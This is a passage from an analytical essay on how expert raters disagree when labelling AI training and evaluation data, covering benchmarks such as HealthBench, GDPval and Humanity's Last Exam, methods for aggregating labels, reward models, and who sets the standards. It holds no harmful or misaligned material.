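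OpenAI did not report a kappa because it considered the usual statistics less suitable for ordered scores. But weighted kappa, which Kumar and colleagues used for empathic conversations, does handle ordered scores. Correcting for chance agreement would be useful here because some models nearly always lost. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's only 12.5 per cent of the time. Two graders who each picked GPT-4o at random at that rate, with no ties, would agree on 78 per cent of its comparisons. For GPT-5, which won 39 per cent, they would agree on 52 per cent. The experts agreed most about the weaker models. OpenAI attributes this to weak work being easier to tell apart from a professional's, but chance would produce some of the pattern.

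Agreement also gives a rough idea of how often each expert is right. Suppose there are only two options, one really is better, nobody awards a tie, and each expert independently picks the better one with probability q. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong:

q² + (1 − q)² = 0.71, which gives q ≈ 0.82

If each expert is right 82 per cent of the time, a majority of three will be right about 92 per cent of the time, so paying for more opinions is worthwhile. But this assumes that every comparison is equally hard. Experts would also agree 71 per cent of the time if 42 per cent of comparisons were obvious and the rest were coin tosses. Each expert would then be right only 71 per cent of the time, and a majority of three would do no better. The majority's real accuracy is probably somewhere between these two cases, or lower if experts tend to make the same mistakes.

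Under the more favourable assumptions, the automated grader would be right about 74 per cent of the time. The 5-point gap in agreement would therefore correspond to a gap of about 8 points in accuracy.

Many of the comparisons seem to have been close. OpenAI took tasks on which GPT-5's work had lost to the professional's and asked other experts how bad the model's work was. In 23 per cent of these ratings, the new expert thought the model's work was better. About half rated it acceptable but weaker. The remaining 29 per cent rated it bad or catastrophic, with about 3 per cent rating it catastrophic. If a label records only which side won, a slightly weaker slide deck and a dangerous diagnosis get the same label.

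Lv, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation*, found almost the same level of agreement for long research reports. They hired 16 people with at least a master's degree to compare 5,651 pairs of AI-written reports. At least three raters judged each pair, and they could not declare a tie. Raw agreement was 71.4 per cent. Chance agreement was about 50 per cent because the reports were in random order, which gives a Fleiss' kappa of 0.428. All the raters chose the same report for 57.8 per cent of pairs.

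The researchers deliberately made the pairs hard by discarding weak reports and keeping the best two for each query. But they also chose raters partly for agreement, requiring candidates to match at least 80 per cent of the researchers' own answers on 20 practice pairs. They also told raters how to rank the qualities when a report was better in some ways and worse in others, starting with whether it answered the question.

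Kappa was highest for law and regulation (0.503) and science and technology (0.476), and lowest for daily life (0.371) and the arts (0.348). Raw agreement ranged from about 75 to 67 per cent, so raters disagreed on about a quarter of the pairs even in law. But a master's degree doesn't make a rater a specialist in the subject being judged. Specialists might have agreed more because they could check the claims, or less because they noticed more to argue about.

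Lv and colleagues treat 71.4 per cent as a practical upper limit for any model trained on these labels. That is right if raters choose at random on the contested pairs. If each rater instead has an independent 83 per cent chance of picking the better report, the majority will be right about 92 per cent of the time, and a good model could agree with the majority much more often than 71 per cent of the time.

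InstructGPT's generalist contractors agreed with each other about 73 per cent of the time, slightly more than the experts in either of these studies. The comparison is loose because most of the contractors' items were much easier. But a developer who replaces generalists with experts and moves to harder tasks shouldn't expect the raters to agree more.

### Physicians marking the same reply

HealthBench, OpenAI's benchmark for health advice, divides the overall judgment of a model's reply into separate criteria. A physician reads a conversation, the reply and one criterion, then marks whether the reply meets it. Each of HealthBench's 34 consensus criteria applies to many conversations.

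In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 marks that 186 physicians gave on the consensus criteria. The marks cover 29,511 cases, each consisting of one reply judged on one criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5 per cent of cases. Because 94 per cent of cases had exactly two graders, nearly every disagreement was one physician against another, with no majority.

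Physicians agreed in 77.5 per cent of cases, compared with 71 per cent for office work. But they marked criteria as met 77 per cent of the time, so they would have agreed in about 65 per cent of cases by chance. Kappa is therefore roughly 0.37, a little lower than for the research reports.

Borgohain and Mariathas then used a statistical model to find out where the variation in the marks came from. The criterion accounted for 15.8 per cent, since some criteria are easier to meet than others. The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4 per cent, so physicians differed little in overall strictness. Neither factor explained the remaining 81.8 per cent. When the researchers removed the marks of seven unusual graders, the split rate fell by only 0.06 percentage points, so a vendor could not resolve the disagreement by dismissing its harshest and most lenient physicians.

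Only part of the 81.8 per cent remainder is disagreement, although Borgohain and Mariathas interpret it mainly as inconsistency in physicians' judgement of particular cases. Their model had no term for the individual case, so the remainder also includes differences between good and bad replies that both physicians recognised. The split rate provides an estimate of the disagreement. With two graders, the average variance within a case is half the split rate, or about 0.11, and the total variance in the marks is 0.18. Disagreement therefore accounts for about 60 per cent of the variation.

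Physicians could also have lasting differences of approach that the 2.4 per cent does not capture. One might always want a reply to send the patient to hospital, while another always wants it to ask about symptoms first. If both passed the same share of replies overall, the model would estimate that they were equally strict and count their disagreements in the remainder. No physician marked the same case twice, so the data cannot separate settled views from momentary slips. Slips may be common, since Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who reviewed borderline breast biopsies a second time repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time.

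The clearest pattern concerns missing information. In a separate exercise, physicians had agreed on tags for some of the conversations. The tags recorded whether any uncertainty came from how the user asked or from medicine itself.

| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases | Physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Missing context or ambiguous wording | 3,420 | 28.0% |

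Physicians agreed about as often on questions that medicine cannot settle as on straightforward ones. Perhaps they know when the evidence is mixed and agree that the model should say so. They may disagree more about what the model should do when context is missing. If a parent asks how much paracetamol to give a child but doesn't mention the child's weight, one physician may want the model to ask for it, while another is content with general advice. The split rates fit this explanation. Physicians split most often on criteria about seeking context, in 30.0 per cent of cases, and least often on criteria about hedging, in 19.2 per cent.

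Adding the missing details to the test conversations could reduce these disagreements, but the benchmark would then no longer measure how well a model handles the incomplete questions that real users ask. The reduction would also be modest, because the tags explain only 3.4 per cent of the variation in whether physicians disagree. It is also hard to tell in advance which cases need a third physician. Borgohain and Mariathas tried to predict disagreements from the meaning of the conversation, reply and criterion, but did no better than chance.

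### Sensitive conversations

Clinicians agreed at a similar rate about replies to people in distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) covers conversations about severe mental illness, suicide and emotional reliance on ChatGPT. Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies and agreed 71 to 77 per cent of the time on whether a reply was desirable or undesirable. More than 170 of the nearly 300 clinicians in OpenAI's network helped with the project, but some wrote model answers or gave general advice, so 170 is not the number who rated replies or the number who rated each one.

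OpenAI describes this reliability as "fair", but the percentages are hard to interpret without knowing how many replies the clinicians approved. Kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54 if they approved half, but between 0.09 and 0.28 if they approved 80 per cent. Psychiatric diagnosis can be unreliable too. Borgohain and Mariathas cite field trials in the United States and Canada in which diagnoses of major depression had a kappa of 0.28, even though the clinicians followed structured criteria.

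Disagreement does less harm when the goal is to compare models, which was the main purpose of OpenAI's review. The clinicians found 39 to 52 per cent fewer undesired replies from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, depending on the topic. With several hundred replies per topic, one clinician's odd verdict barely changes the result. An odd verdict would matter much more in a rubric, where a single expert's choice affects every answer to a prompt. But averaging doesn't remove a preference that all the clinicians share, for example if they all learned what counts as desirable from the same OpenAI guidance.

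### Stated criteria and actual scores

An expert's scores can also depart from that expert's own stated criteria. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard*, Lin, Hirota and colleagues (2026) studied nine people who had scored patent-based business proposals on six qualities, including technical validity, market size and innovativeness. Three were language-technology researchers and six worked in the IT industry. The team later asked them to describe their background and how they assigned scores, and to explain their scores for several example proposals.

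The researchers then adjusted a copy of Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, to imitate each expert. They used a technique that makes small, targeted changes to a model from a few examples. When the examples came with only the expert's background, the models matched the experts' exact scores 20 to 39 per cent of the time. When the researchers added the expert's stated criteria, accuracy fell for seven of the nine experts, stayed the same for one and rose for one. When they also added explanations of the example scores, accuracy was still lower than with background alone for seven experts.

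Most of the declines were small. Each expert had about 49 test proposals, so a fall of three percentage points could come from one or two proposals. The exception was imitation of one expert, which fell from 31.67 to 18.33 per cent. Lin and colleagues suggest that experts rely partly on knowledge they can't put into words, and that criteria written after the scoring may be rationalisations.

A small model may also be bad at following criteria. This one matched the experts' innovativeness scores only 4 per cent of the time on average, less often than random guessing would even on a ten-point scale. Still, the result is consistent with *JudgmentBench*, where attorneys' choices between legal answers followed the intended order of quality far more closely than their rubric scores did. Together, the two results are a reason to test a rubric against its author's choices before training on it.

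About three months after the original scoring, the experts scored some of the proposals again. They gave the same score 37.5 per cent of the time and otherwise moved it one point up or down. All the reported shares are multiples of one eighth, which suggests that few scores were compared, so the exact figure deserves little weight. But if experts often change their own scores, no model or colleague can be expected to match them every time.

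### Exam answers that other experts reject

Questions with a single correct answer seem to leave less room for disagreement. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 such questions, 41 per cent of them in mathematics. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how nearly 1,000 experts from more than 500 institutions wrote them. The organisers paid $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Human reviewers saw a question only after several leading models had failed to answer it correctly. Each question then received one to three reviews in a first round, and organisers and expert reviewers approved the final set.

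The research organisation FutureHouse found that about 29 per cent of the chemistry and biology questions in Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the exam's reviewers had spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to check its accuracy in full. The exam's organisers later checked a health-related subset themselves and put the rate at 18 per cent, or 25 per cent under a rule that counted disagreement more readily.

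Requiring questions to defeat leading models probably made errors more common. If a question's official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the test. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions got through. If 5 per cent of the attempts had a wrong official answer and all of those got through, human reviewers would have had to find about 3,500 faulty questions among the 13,000, or 27 per cent.

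In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba rechecked the whole exam. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several models, and their own experts made the final decisions. They accepted 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and left 689 uncertain. These figures overstate the number of wrong answers, because some revisions corrected only the formatting or the explanation. Of the questions that failed the first check, 37 per cent in mathematics and 38 per cent in biology and medicine had a wrong official answer.

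In physics, engineering and the humanities, the auditors usually could not decide whether the answer was right. They left questions uncertain because experts could not resolve a disagreement, because the answer depended on an unusual assumption, or because checking it required knowledge the auditors didn't have. On difficult questions, even a second team of experts can therefore be unsure whether the first expert was wrong.

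Some of the corrections are themselves debatable. One involves a question about speculative decoding, which speeds up a language model by having a draft model propose words that a target model accepts or rejects. The question was what share of words the target should accept if the same model plays both roles. The official answer was slightly less than 1, because the two roles use different calculations on the computer chip, which produces small numerical differences. The auditors changed it to exactly 1, which is correct in theory, but an engineer who has measured the rate on real hardware might defend the original. The two answers reflect different readings of the question, and its author could have avoided the problem by specifying which was meant.

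GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 14 to 52 per cent on questions where the auditors had changed the wording or the answer. Some of that increase may be circular, because models helped the auditors find suspicious questions and propose repairs, which may have tilted the new answers towards what models tend to say. But a rise of 38 points is hard to explain that way alone, so models were probably losing many points before the audit for disagreeing with a mistaken expert.

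### Near-perfect agreement on narrow questions

Experts hardly disagreed in one benchmark from November 2026. Singh, Yogin and colleagues (2026), in *MKA*, present 200 professional tasks that depend on images, plans and charts. In one of ten similar tasks published separately as examples, an agent has to use two charts to trace staff movements between 15 departments, then produce a spreadsheet that ranks where each department's staff came from. For 50 of the 200 tasks, three experts who didn't know which model had done the work marked each criterion in the rubric as passed or failed. Pairs of experts gave the same mark 99.8 per cent of the time, and Fleiss' kappa was 0.996.

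| Study | Raters | Question | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *GDPval* | Three professionals per attempt | Which piece of work is better? | 70.8% | Not reported |
| Lv and colleagues | At least three graduates per pair, from a pool of 16 | Which report is better? | 71.4% | 0.428 |
| OpenAI | Psychiatrists and psychologists | Is this reply desirable? | 71–77% | Not reported |
| Borgohain and Mariathas | Usually two physicians per case, from a pool of 186 | Does this reply meet a shared criterion? | 77.5% | About 0.37, calculated from the split and pass rates |
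| Singh and colleagues | Three professionals per task | Does this work contain a specified value or feature? | 99.8% | 0.996 |

Singh and colleagues expected near-unanimous marks because their criteria are objective checks, such as whether a calculated value falls within a stated tolerance or a required field is present. They also tested only the criteria with higher weights, which make up just over half of the total. HealthBench's physicians also marked one criterion at a time and still split in more than a fifth of cases, so using a rubric doesn't explain the result by itself. Deciding whether a reply seeks enough context usually takes more judgement than checking whether a spreadsheet contains a particular number.

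Because the criteria are so narrow, most of the judgement happens before the raters begin. An expert spent three to eight hours on each task, gathering the files, producing a reference solution and writing the rubric. If a rater has to check that a total is within 1 per cent of $4.2 million, for example, the expert has already decided which total matters, how to calculate it and how much error to allow. The three raters can all agree on whether the work meets that criterion, even if each would have chosen a different criterion.

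The same would be true of Anna's condo sale. Any three accountants would agree on whether a reply mentions the deadline in August 2027, but they might not agree that a good reply has to mention it. Suppose two accountants each write ten equally weighted criteria for her question, with six in common. A reply that meets all of the first accountant's criteria and none of the four that only the second wrote would score 10 out of 10 on the first rubric and 6 out of 10 on the second, even though the accountants could agree completely on whether it meets each criterion.

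Narrow criteria that produce high agreement also appeal to developers because a model judge can apply them cheaply. The automated grader in the study by Singh and colleagues agreed with the experts on 96.2 per cent of marks. If a vendor judges its rubric writers by how consistently others can apply their criteria, the writers have a reason to ask for things that are easy to check and omit more important things that are hard to check. For example, a lawyer writing a rubric might require a memo to cite a particular clause but include no criterion for whether its advice is wise.

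Small error rates also add up across a long rubric, and the tasks have 71 criteria on average. If errors were independent and equally common for every criterion, two experts would differ on at least one criterion in about 13 per cent of tasks, while an expert and the automated grader would differ in about 94 per cent. A single wrong mark could change a score that requires a model to meet every criterion, such as Mercor's Pass@1. Singh and colleagues avoid this by scoring models on the weighted share of criteria they meet.

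To find out whether experts would choose the same criteria, a developer could ask two of them to write rubrics independently for the same task, and then score the same answers with both rubrics. Singh and colleagues had a second expert from the same occupation review each task, which should catch factual errors. But a reviewer who sees a finished rubric may accept reasonable criteria that they would not have written, and may not notice missing ones.

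## How disagreement is settled and whose standards prevail

A developer usually needs one label or one rubric for each task, even when its experts disagree, so someone has to decide how to combine their views. That decision can change what the model learns even if no expert changes their mind.

### Six ways to settle one question

Suppose a user has had lower back pain for three weeks, mentions no other symptoms and asks what to do. Five physicians rate how strongly a good reply should urge the user to see a doctor. A rating of 1 means not mentioning doctors, 2 means suggesting a visit if the pain gets worse, 3 means suggesting a routine appointment, and 5 means urging the user to book one now. Three physicians choose 2 and two choose 5.

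| Method | What goes into the training data | What the model learns |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 2 | To give the milder advice, as if all five physicians had agreed |
| Average | 3.2 | To suggest a routine appointment, which none of the five chose |
| Discussion | Whatever the five agree on | A better rule, or the view of the most persistent physician |
| Senior reviewer's decision | 2 or 5 | The reviewer's own threshold |
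| Discarding the question | Nothing | Nothing about borderline cases like this one |
| Keeping every rating | Three 2s and two 5s | Usually the milder advice, unless the developer also changes how it trains the model |

A majority vote depends partly on who happens to be on the panel. If physicians in general favour the milder advice by 60 to 40, a random panel of three will vote for the stronger advice about 35 per cent of the time. An average works well when the ratings cluster around it, but here it matches neither group's ratings. Discussion can produce an answer that wasn't on the scale. The two physicians who chose 5 may explain that they are worried about numbness or fever, and all five may then agree that the reply should ask about both.

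A senior reviewer makes the labels more consistent, but if the same person settles every dispute, that person's threshold determines the labels for all the hard cases. Discarding contested items avoids this but leaves the hard cases out of the data. *Diverging Preferences* notes that the public release of HelpSteer2, for example, excludes pairs on which raters disagreed strongly. A model trained on medical data filtered this way would have to generalize from clear cases, such as crushing chest pain and a paper cut, to unclear ones, such as back pain.

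Even if a developer keeps every rating, training can nearly remove the minority's view from the model's replies. Suppose the developer turns five ratings into preference labels, three for a mild reply and two for an urgent one. A reward model that fits these labels will score the mild reply higher by log(3/2), or about 0.41. If reinforcement learning runs to its optimum, it multiplies the odds of the mild reply by exp(0.41/β), where β is the strength of the penalty for moving away from the starting model. If the two replies start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the odds become about 58 to 1. The language model then gives the majority's advice 98 per cent of the time, even though the reward model represents the split correctly.

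In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested several of these methods with members of the public. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate replies to prompts about gender, and used the toxicity ratings to train seven models. Raters gave different ratings to the same reply about 85 per cent of the time.

| How the researchers handled disagreement | Change in the models' toxicity score |
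|---|---|
| Kept every rating | −0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings | −0.229 |
| Took the majority vote | −0.158 |
| Used only the first rater's rating | −0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | −0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information. Some of the difference may come from the amount of data, since there were 5,475 toxicity ratings but only about 260 replies on which everyone agreed. The amount of data can't easily explain why averaging did so much better than majority vote, because both methods reduce each reply's ratings to one. However, the experiment measured only toxicity, and a less toxic model doesn't necessarily represent its raters more faithfully.

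### Reward models that hide a split

*Diverging Preferences* shows how often a reward model scores a pair of answers as if raters had agreed when they had not. The researchers used two datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref. Four people compared each of MultiPref's 10,000 pairs. Raters preferred different answers in 24 per cent of the HelpSteer2 pairs and 39 per cent of the MultiPref pairs.

A reward model trained on combined HelpSteer2 ratings scored two answers 1.57 points apart on average when raters agreed which was better, and 0.86 points apart when they agreed on a tie. When raters were split, with strong preferences on both sides, the average gap was 1.34 points, closer to a clear win than to a tie. Training on every rater's label didn't solve the problem. Given one contested pair and one agreed pair, the standard reward models picked out the contested one only 40 to 49 per cent of the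 time, slightly worse than guessing.

The researchers then trained reward models to predict a spread of scores as well as an average. These models picked out the contested pair 58 to 65 per cent of the time, and the best of them predicted raters' choices as accurately as the standard models did. A developer could use the predicted spread to decide which items need more raters. This approach may not work as well for experts, since Borgohain and Mariathas could not predict physicians' disagreements better than chance.

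Model judges had the same problem. On MultiPref, a model judge picked a winner in 74 per cent of the pairs raters disagreed on and 73 per cent of those they agreed on. When raters were split between two refusals and only one encouraged the user to seek professional help, the judge favoured that one 77 per cent of the time and the other 12 per cent. These were refusals of potentially harmful requests, not medical advice, but a judge with the same preference would settle the back pain question in favour of the two physicians in the minority.

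Later work has tried to represent disagreement in more detail. A bell curve describes the five physicians badly because it peaks near 3, where none of their ratings fall. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that can predict several separate peaks, and does so more often when human ratings are polarised. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) addresses another problem, that the scale of the scores can't be determined from choices between two answers. If a model doubles both the gap between two answers and the spread of opinion about each, it predicts exactly the same choices. To fix the scale, the paper adds rough labels of each answer's quality, which a language model can supply.

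Even algorithms designed to predict each rater separately tend to make larger errors for raters who disagree with others more often. Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) found this in *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, which tested 15 such algorithms on 46 datasets of ratings on subjects such as politeness and hate speech. They found no evidence that predictions were worse for raters who had supplied less data. If this holds for experts, collecting more ratings from a dissenting physician might not be enough for a model to learn that physician's reasons.

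Developers also have to decide what to do with disagreement after they record it. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) warns that methods meant to preserve diversity can still end up choosing one acceptable answer and training the model towards it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) surveys ways to avoid this, such as training a separate reward model for each group or adapting the reward to each user.

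### When model judges disagree

In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (October 2026) treat disagreement between model judges as a reason not to train on an answer. They first trained the same small model on the same medical rubrics with five different judges. Its HealthBench score rose from 0.257 to between 0.296 and 0.339, depending on the judge. Training on the average of scores from two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and DeepSeek-V3.1, gave 0.307, less than with DeepSeek alone.

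Their method, RaRE, makes two changes. The first gives more weight to a confident judge. Each judge rates an answer from 1 to 5, and the researchers read off the probability it assigns to each rating. From these they calculate an expected rating E and a variance, and combine the judges as follows:

reward = (1/5) × Σ cE / Σ c, where c = 1 / (1 + variance)

Suppose two judges rate an urgent reply about back pain. One puts all its probability on a rating of 5, so its variance is 0 and its weight is 1. The other splits its probability evenly between 1 and 3, so its expected rating is 2, its variance is 1 and its weight is 0.5. The weighted rating is (1 × 5 + 0.5 × 2)/1.5 = 4, which gives a reward of 0.8, compared with 0.7 for a plain average.

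The second change removes answers when the judges' scores differ too much. The limit in the medical tests was 30 per cent of the scale, and these two judges are 75 per cent apart. RaRE therefore replaces the urgent reply's reward with the average reward for the model's other attempts at the same question. An attempt with an average reward has no influence on training, so the model learns neither to repeat the urgent reply nor to avoid it.

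Dropping about 5 per cent of attempts in this way raised the score for Gemini and DeepSeek from 0.307 to 0.347. Confidence weighting didn't help by itself, but the two changes together gave a score of 0.364. The weighting requires access to the judges' probabilities, so the researchers paired DeepSeek with GPT-4o-mini for it. GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench test, which may have inflated the result. On GPQA Diamond, the gain over the best single judge was only 0.6 percentage points.

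RaRE can remove unreliable scores cheaply, but it responds to disagreement between models, which may not match disagreement between physicians. If both judges give high scores to replies that recommend a doctor, the back pain question will look settled. If their scores differ for reasons no physician would care about, RaRE will drop a good answer.

### Mistakes, unclear instructions and values

Whether experts should try to reach agreement depends on why they disagree. One physician may have chosen a rating of 5 because they mistakenly believed that three weeks of back pain usually means something serious, in which case evidence should change their mind. Another may have imagined an elderly user because the instructions didn't give an age, and clearer instructions should change that physician's rating.

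Raters can still disagree after both because their values differ. Suppose all five physicians accept that one in 100 users like this one has a serious condition that an early visit would catch. Urging all such users to book an appointment would then lead to 99 unnecessary visits for every useful one, and the physicians could still disagree about whether catching the one case justifies the other visits.

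*Diverging Preferences* counts the causes of disagreement in ordinary chat data, allowing more than one cause per pair of answers. Errors in the answers played a part in 14 per cent of the contested MultiPref pairs examined and 24 per cent of those from HelpSteer2. The figures were 20 and 22 per cent for ambiguous requests, and 38 and 44 per cent for differing tastes in length. Errors probably matter more in expert work, where they are harder to notice. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) adds that some labels reflect only a weak preference or none at all. A physician who has no view on the back pain question still has to choose an answer, and combining that choice with four considered opinions gives it the same weight as each of them.

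Thomson Reuters, which sells legal and tax information, clarifies its instructions before experts label most of the data. In *Thomson*, Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026) cite a review that found at least one weakness, such as an ambiguous definition or a missing edge case, in 77 per cent of published guidelines for human evaluation. They recommend using a language model to look for these weaknesses, with people checking for bias and ethical problems. The experts then label a small batch chosen for its difficult cases. They work independently, so that nobody follows the first person to speak, then discuss their differences and revise the guidelines.

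The experts label the full set only after this. They discuss only the items they still disagree on, and a neutral expert decides any they can't resolve. The agreed labels, rather than a majority vote, become the standard for checking model judges. Chen and colleagues recommend this workflow from experience and don't compare it with a simpler one.

*ShiJianBench* (2026), a test of AI investment advisers, provides a little evidence that this kind of preparation helps. Its annotators labelled pilot sets and revised the guidelines until agreement was stable. Two annotators who had not worked on the guidelines then labelled 30 conversations, with agreement scores of 0.9 for logic and 0.78 for realism. They could apparently apply the guidelines as intended, unlike the colleague who misread the rubric for the Kasavu saree.

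In the back pain case, the workflow would probably reveal that the user's age was missing. But if the physicians still disagreed about unnecessary visits, it would produce a single label anyway, and a developer couldn't tell from the finished data that the label recorded a choice between values. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) at least treat such cases separately in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*. At their company, Forum AI, a senior expert settles ordinary disputes, while a larger group considers cases of "reasonable pluralism" and takes a majority vote if it can't agree.

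### Who decides what a good answer is

Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, told the economist Tyler Cowen that there was no correct answer to whether to rely on consensus or on "a handful of the top experts". Their interview was recorded in October 2025 and published as Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work*. Cowen asked about poets, whom Mercor was paying $150 an hour. Foody said he wanted poets to agree to some extent about good work, but not too much, because unusual judgements help with unusual cases.

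Cowen mentioned studies in which people preferred AI-generated poems that readers with "taste" considered worse, and asked whose side Foody took. Foody said Mercor generally thinks about what heavy users of AI products would want, but that researchers and product leaders at the AI companies decide how to weigh users' preferences against experts'. He is well placed to know who gives the instructions, but he also has a reason to present his company as a neutral supplier. Mercor still chooses which poets to offer those companies.

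Cowen was uneasy about giving living poets so much influence, because he thinks most of the best poetry is old. Foody expected that models would eventually learn the tastes of many periods and match them to each user. That would reduce the conflict over poetry, but someone would still have to decide which experts represent a period or a school.

Forum AI's process shows how much power the people who write the guidelines can have. Senior experts explain their reasoning in interviews, a small internal group turns the interviews into standards, and a mostly separate pool of experts applies them. According to Goldfarb and colleagues, this pool's role is "not to redefine the standards". Its members may have decades of experience, but they use it to judge whether answers meet standards that others wrote.

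A single line in the guidelines can also create agreement. Suppose a developer tells the five physicians, "If in doubt, recommend seeing a doctor." If the three who chose 2 follow this instruction and choose 5, all five will agree, although nobody's medical opinion has changed. Someone who saw only the final labels could mistake them for a consensus among physicians.

The experiment by Ali and colleagues allows a rough comparison between the choice of raters and the choice of method for handling their disagreements. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.084 more than taking a majority vote did. The researchers' choice of method therefore had more than twice the effect here of replacing men with women as raters. The gap might be smaller for groups that disagree more than men and women did in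 this experiment.

Staff at AI companies also write more general rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document that sets out how the company's models should behave. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), anyone at the company can propose changes, dozens of people have written parts of it, and staff from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI argues that even a very capable model needs such a document, because intelligence doesn't determine how to weigh one value against another.

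Guideline writers don't fully control how a model behaves, because raters interpret vague instructions in their own ways and training can produce behaviour that nobody asked for. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. A published rule at least lets outsiders tell whether a behaviour is intended. But vendors' instructions to raters are usually confidential, so a user who keeps being told to see a doctor can't find out whether that reflects medical opinion or one line in a guideline.

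### Experts, users and the public

The argument for giving experts the final say is strongest when an answer can be wrong or dangerous. Goldfarb and colleagues cite the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, who concluded that expert intuition is reliable when a field has regular patterns and experts get enough feedback to learn them. Physicians sometimes get this feedback, for example when they find out that an infection caused a patient's back pain.

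The same argument is weaker for Forum AI's first application, which includes judging whether AI answers about the news are neutral. Its experts agreed fairly well, but a political analyst rarely gets feedback that proves an answer was neutral. Forum AI tries to compensate by choosing experts with different professional and intellectual backgrounds. This makes one faction less likely to set the standard, but it doesn't give the public a say.

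Users and the public have a stronger claim when the question is what to value. Physicians can estimate that one user in 100 has a serious condition, but patients spend the time and money on the other 99 visits. Ali and colleagues argue that expert knowledge should support democratic participation rather than replace it. A developer could do this by asking physicians to estimate the risk and asking a broad sample of people how many unnecessary visits they would accept. Users can't always judge the risk, though, and a majority might accept dangers that fall mainly on a minority.

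A model also doesn't have to give everyone the same answer. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) describes three ways to reflect a range of views. A model can present several reasonable answers, adopt a particular perspective when asked, or match the distribution of views in a population. The first would suit the back pain question, because the model could explain the risk and let the user decide. The second would let a clinic set its own policy. The third would be a poor choice, because chance would determine whether a user got the urgent advice.

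OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes an attempt to bring public views into the Model Spec. About 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts on subjects where people might reasonably want different things. For each prompt, they ranked four possible answers, explained their ranking and wrote their own criteria. A reasoning model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 per cent of the time. Most of the disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

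The 80 per cent figure measures public support for the Model Spec only indirectly. The participants never read the document, and OpenAI's staff chose the prompts. The model that applied the Spec had also learned from human preferences, which may have brought its rankings closer to the participants'.

OpenAI used a researcher and an automated process to turn the differences into proposed changes, and staff then decided which to adopt. The company clarified its rules on political content for broad audiences, according to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary. It declined or postponed changes on political content tailored to particular groups and on erotica for adults. Its reasons included risks that participants couldn't see from individual prompts, such as large-scale political persuasion. That is a fair reason not to adopt every popular proposal,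 but it means the public's role was only advisory.

Public input has also gone directly into training. In the 2024 project Collective Constitutional AI, researchers used public deliberation to write a model's principles. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* reports that the resulting model showed less bias on nine social dimensions and did equally well on standard tests. This is evidence that public participation need not make a model less capable, though bias scores don't measure whether participants would recognise their views in its answers.

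OpenAI's exercise focused on preferences that participants shared and left disagreements to future research, so it gave little guidance on questions like the one about back pain, where people weigh the same risk differently. The company also did not ask participants whether its final proposals matched what they had meant.

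## Measuring how concentrated rater influence is

One line in a guideline can change every physician's label, so the number of physicians on a project is a poor measure of how many people influence the model. A better measure has to reflect how unevenly raters divide the work and how many mistakes they share. That measure would still describe only the data. To find out how one rater affected the model, a developer has to compare it with a model trained without that rater's work, or estimate the difference.

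### Unequal shares of the work

If pᵢ is rater i's share of the data, then

effective number of raters = 1 / Σ pᵢ²

Squaring each rater's share of the items and adding the squares gives the probability that two items drawn at random, with replacement, came from the same rater. With n equally active raters, this probability is 1/n, so its reciprocal, the effective number of raters, is n.

Suppose a project has 200 raters. Twenty of them write 80 per cent of the data in equal parts, and the other 180 divide the rest equally. Each busy rater has a share of 0.04 and each occasional rater a share of about 0.0011:

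20 × 0.04² + 180 × 0.0011² ≈ 0.0322, and 1 / 0.0322 ≈ 31

Recruiting more occasional raters would hardly raise the effective number. Even if 10,000 people divided the last 20 per cent of the work, it would stay below 31.3. Anthropic's crowdworkers had roughly this skew at one stage in 2022, so their effective number may have been lower than that of InstructGPT's 40 contractors, depending on how evenly those contractors divided their work.

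A single figure for a whole project can also hide how few raters cover a particular subject. If 60 physicians contribute equally but only two write the cardiology rubrics, the effective number of raters is 60 overall but 2 for cardiology.

Researchers studied the effects of skewed contributions before RLHF was common. In *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?*, Geva, Goldberg and Berant (2019) examined three datasets of language puzzles and questions written by crowdworkers. The paper gives the shares of the five busiest writers, which is enough to calculate an upper limit on the effective number of writers.

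| Dataset | Writers | Share of the five busiest | Effective number, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 380 | 22% | 67 |
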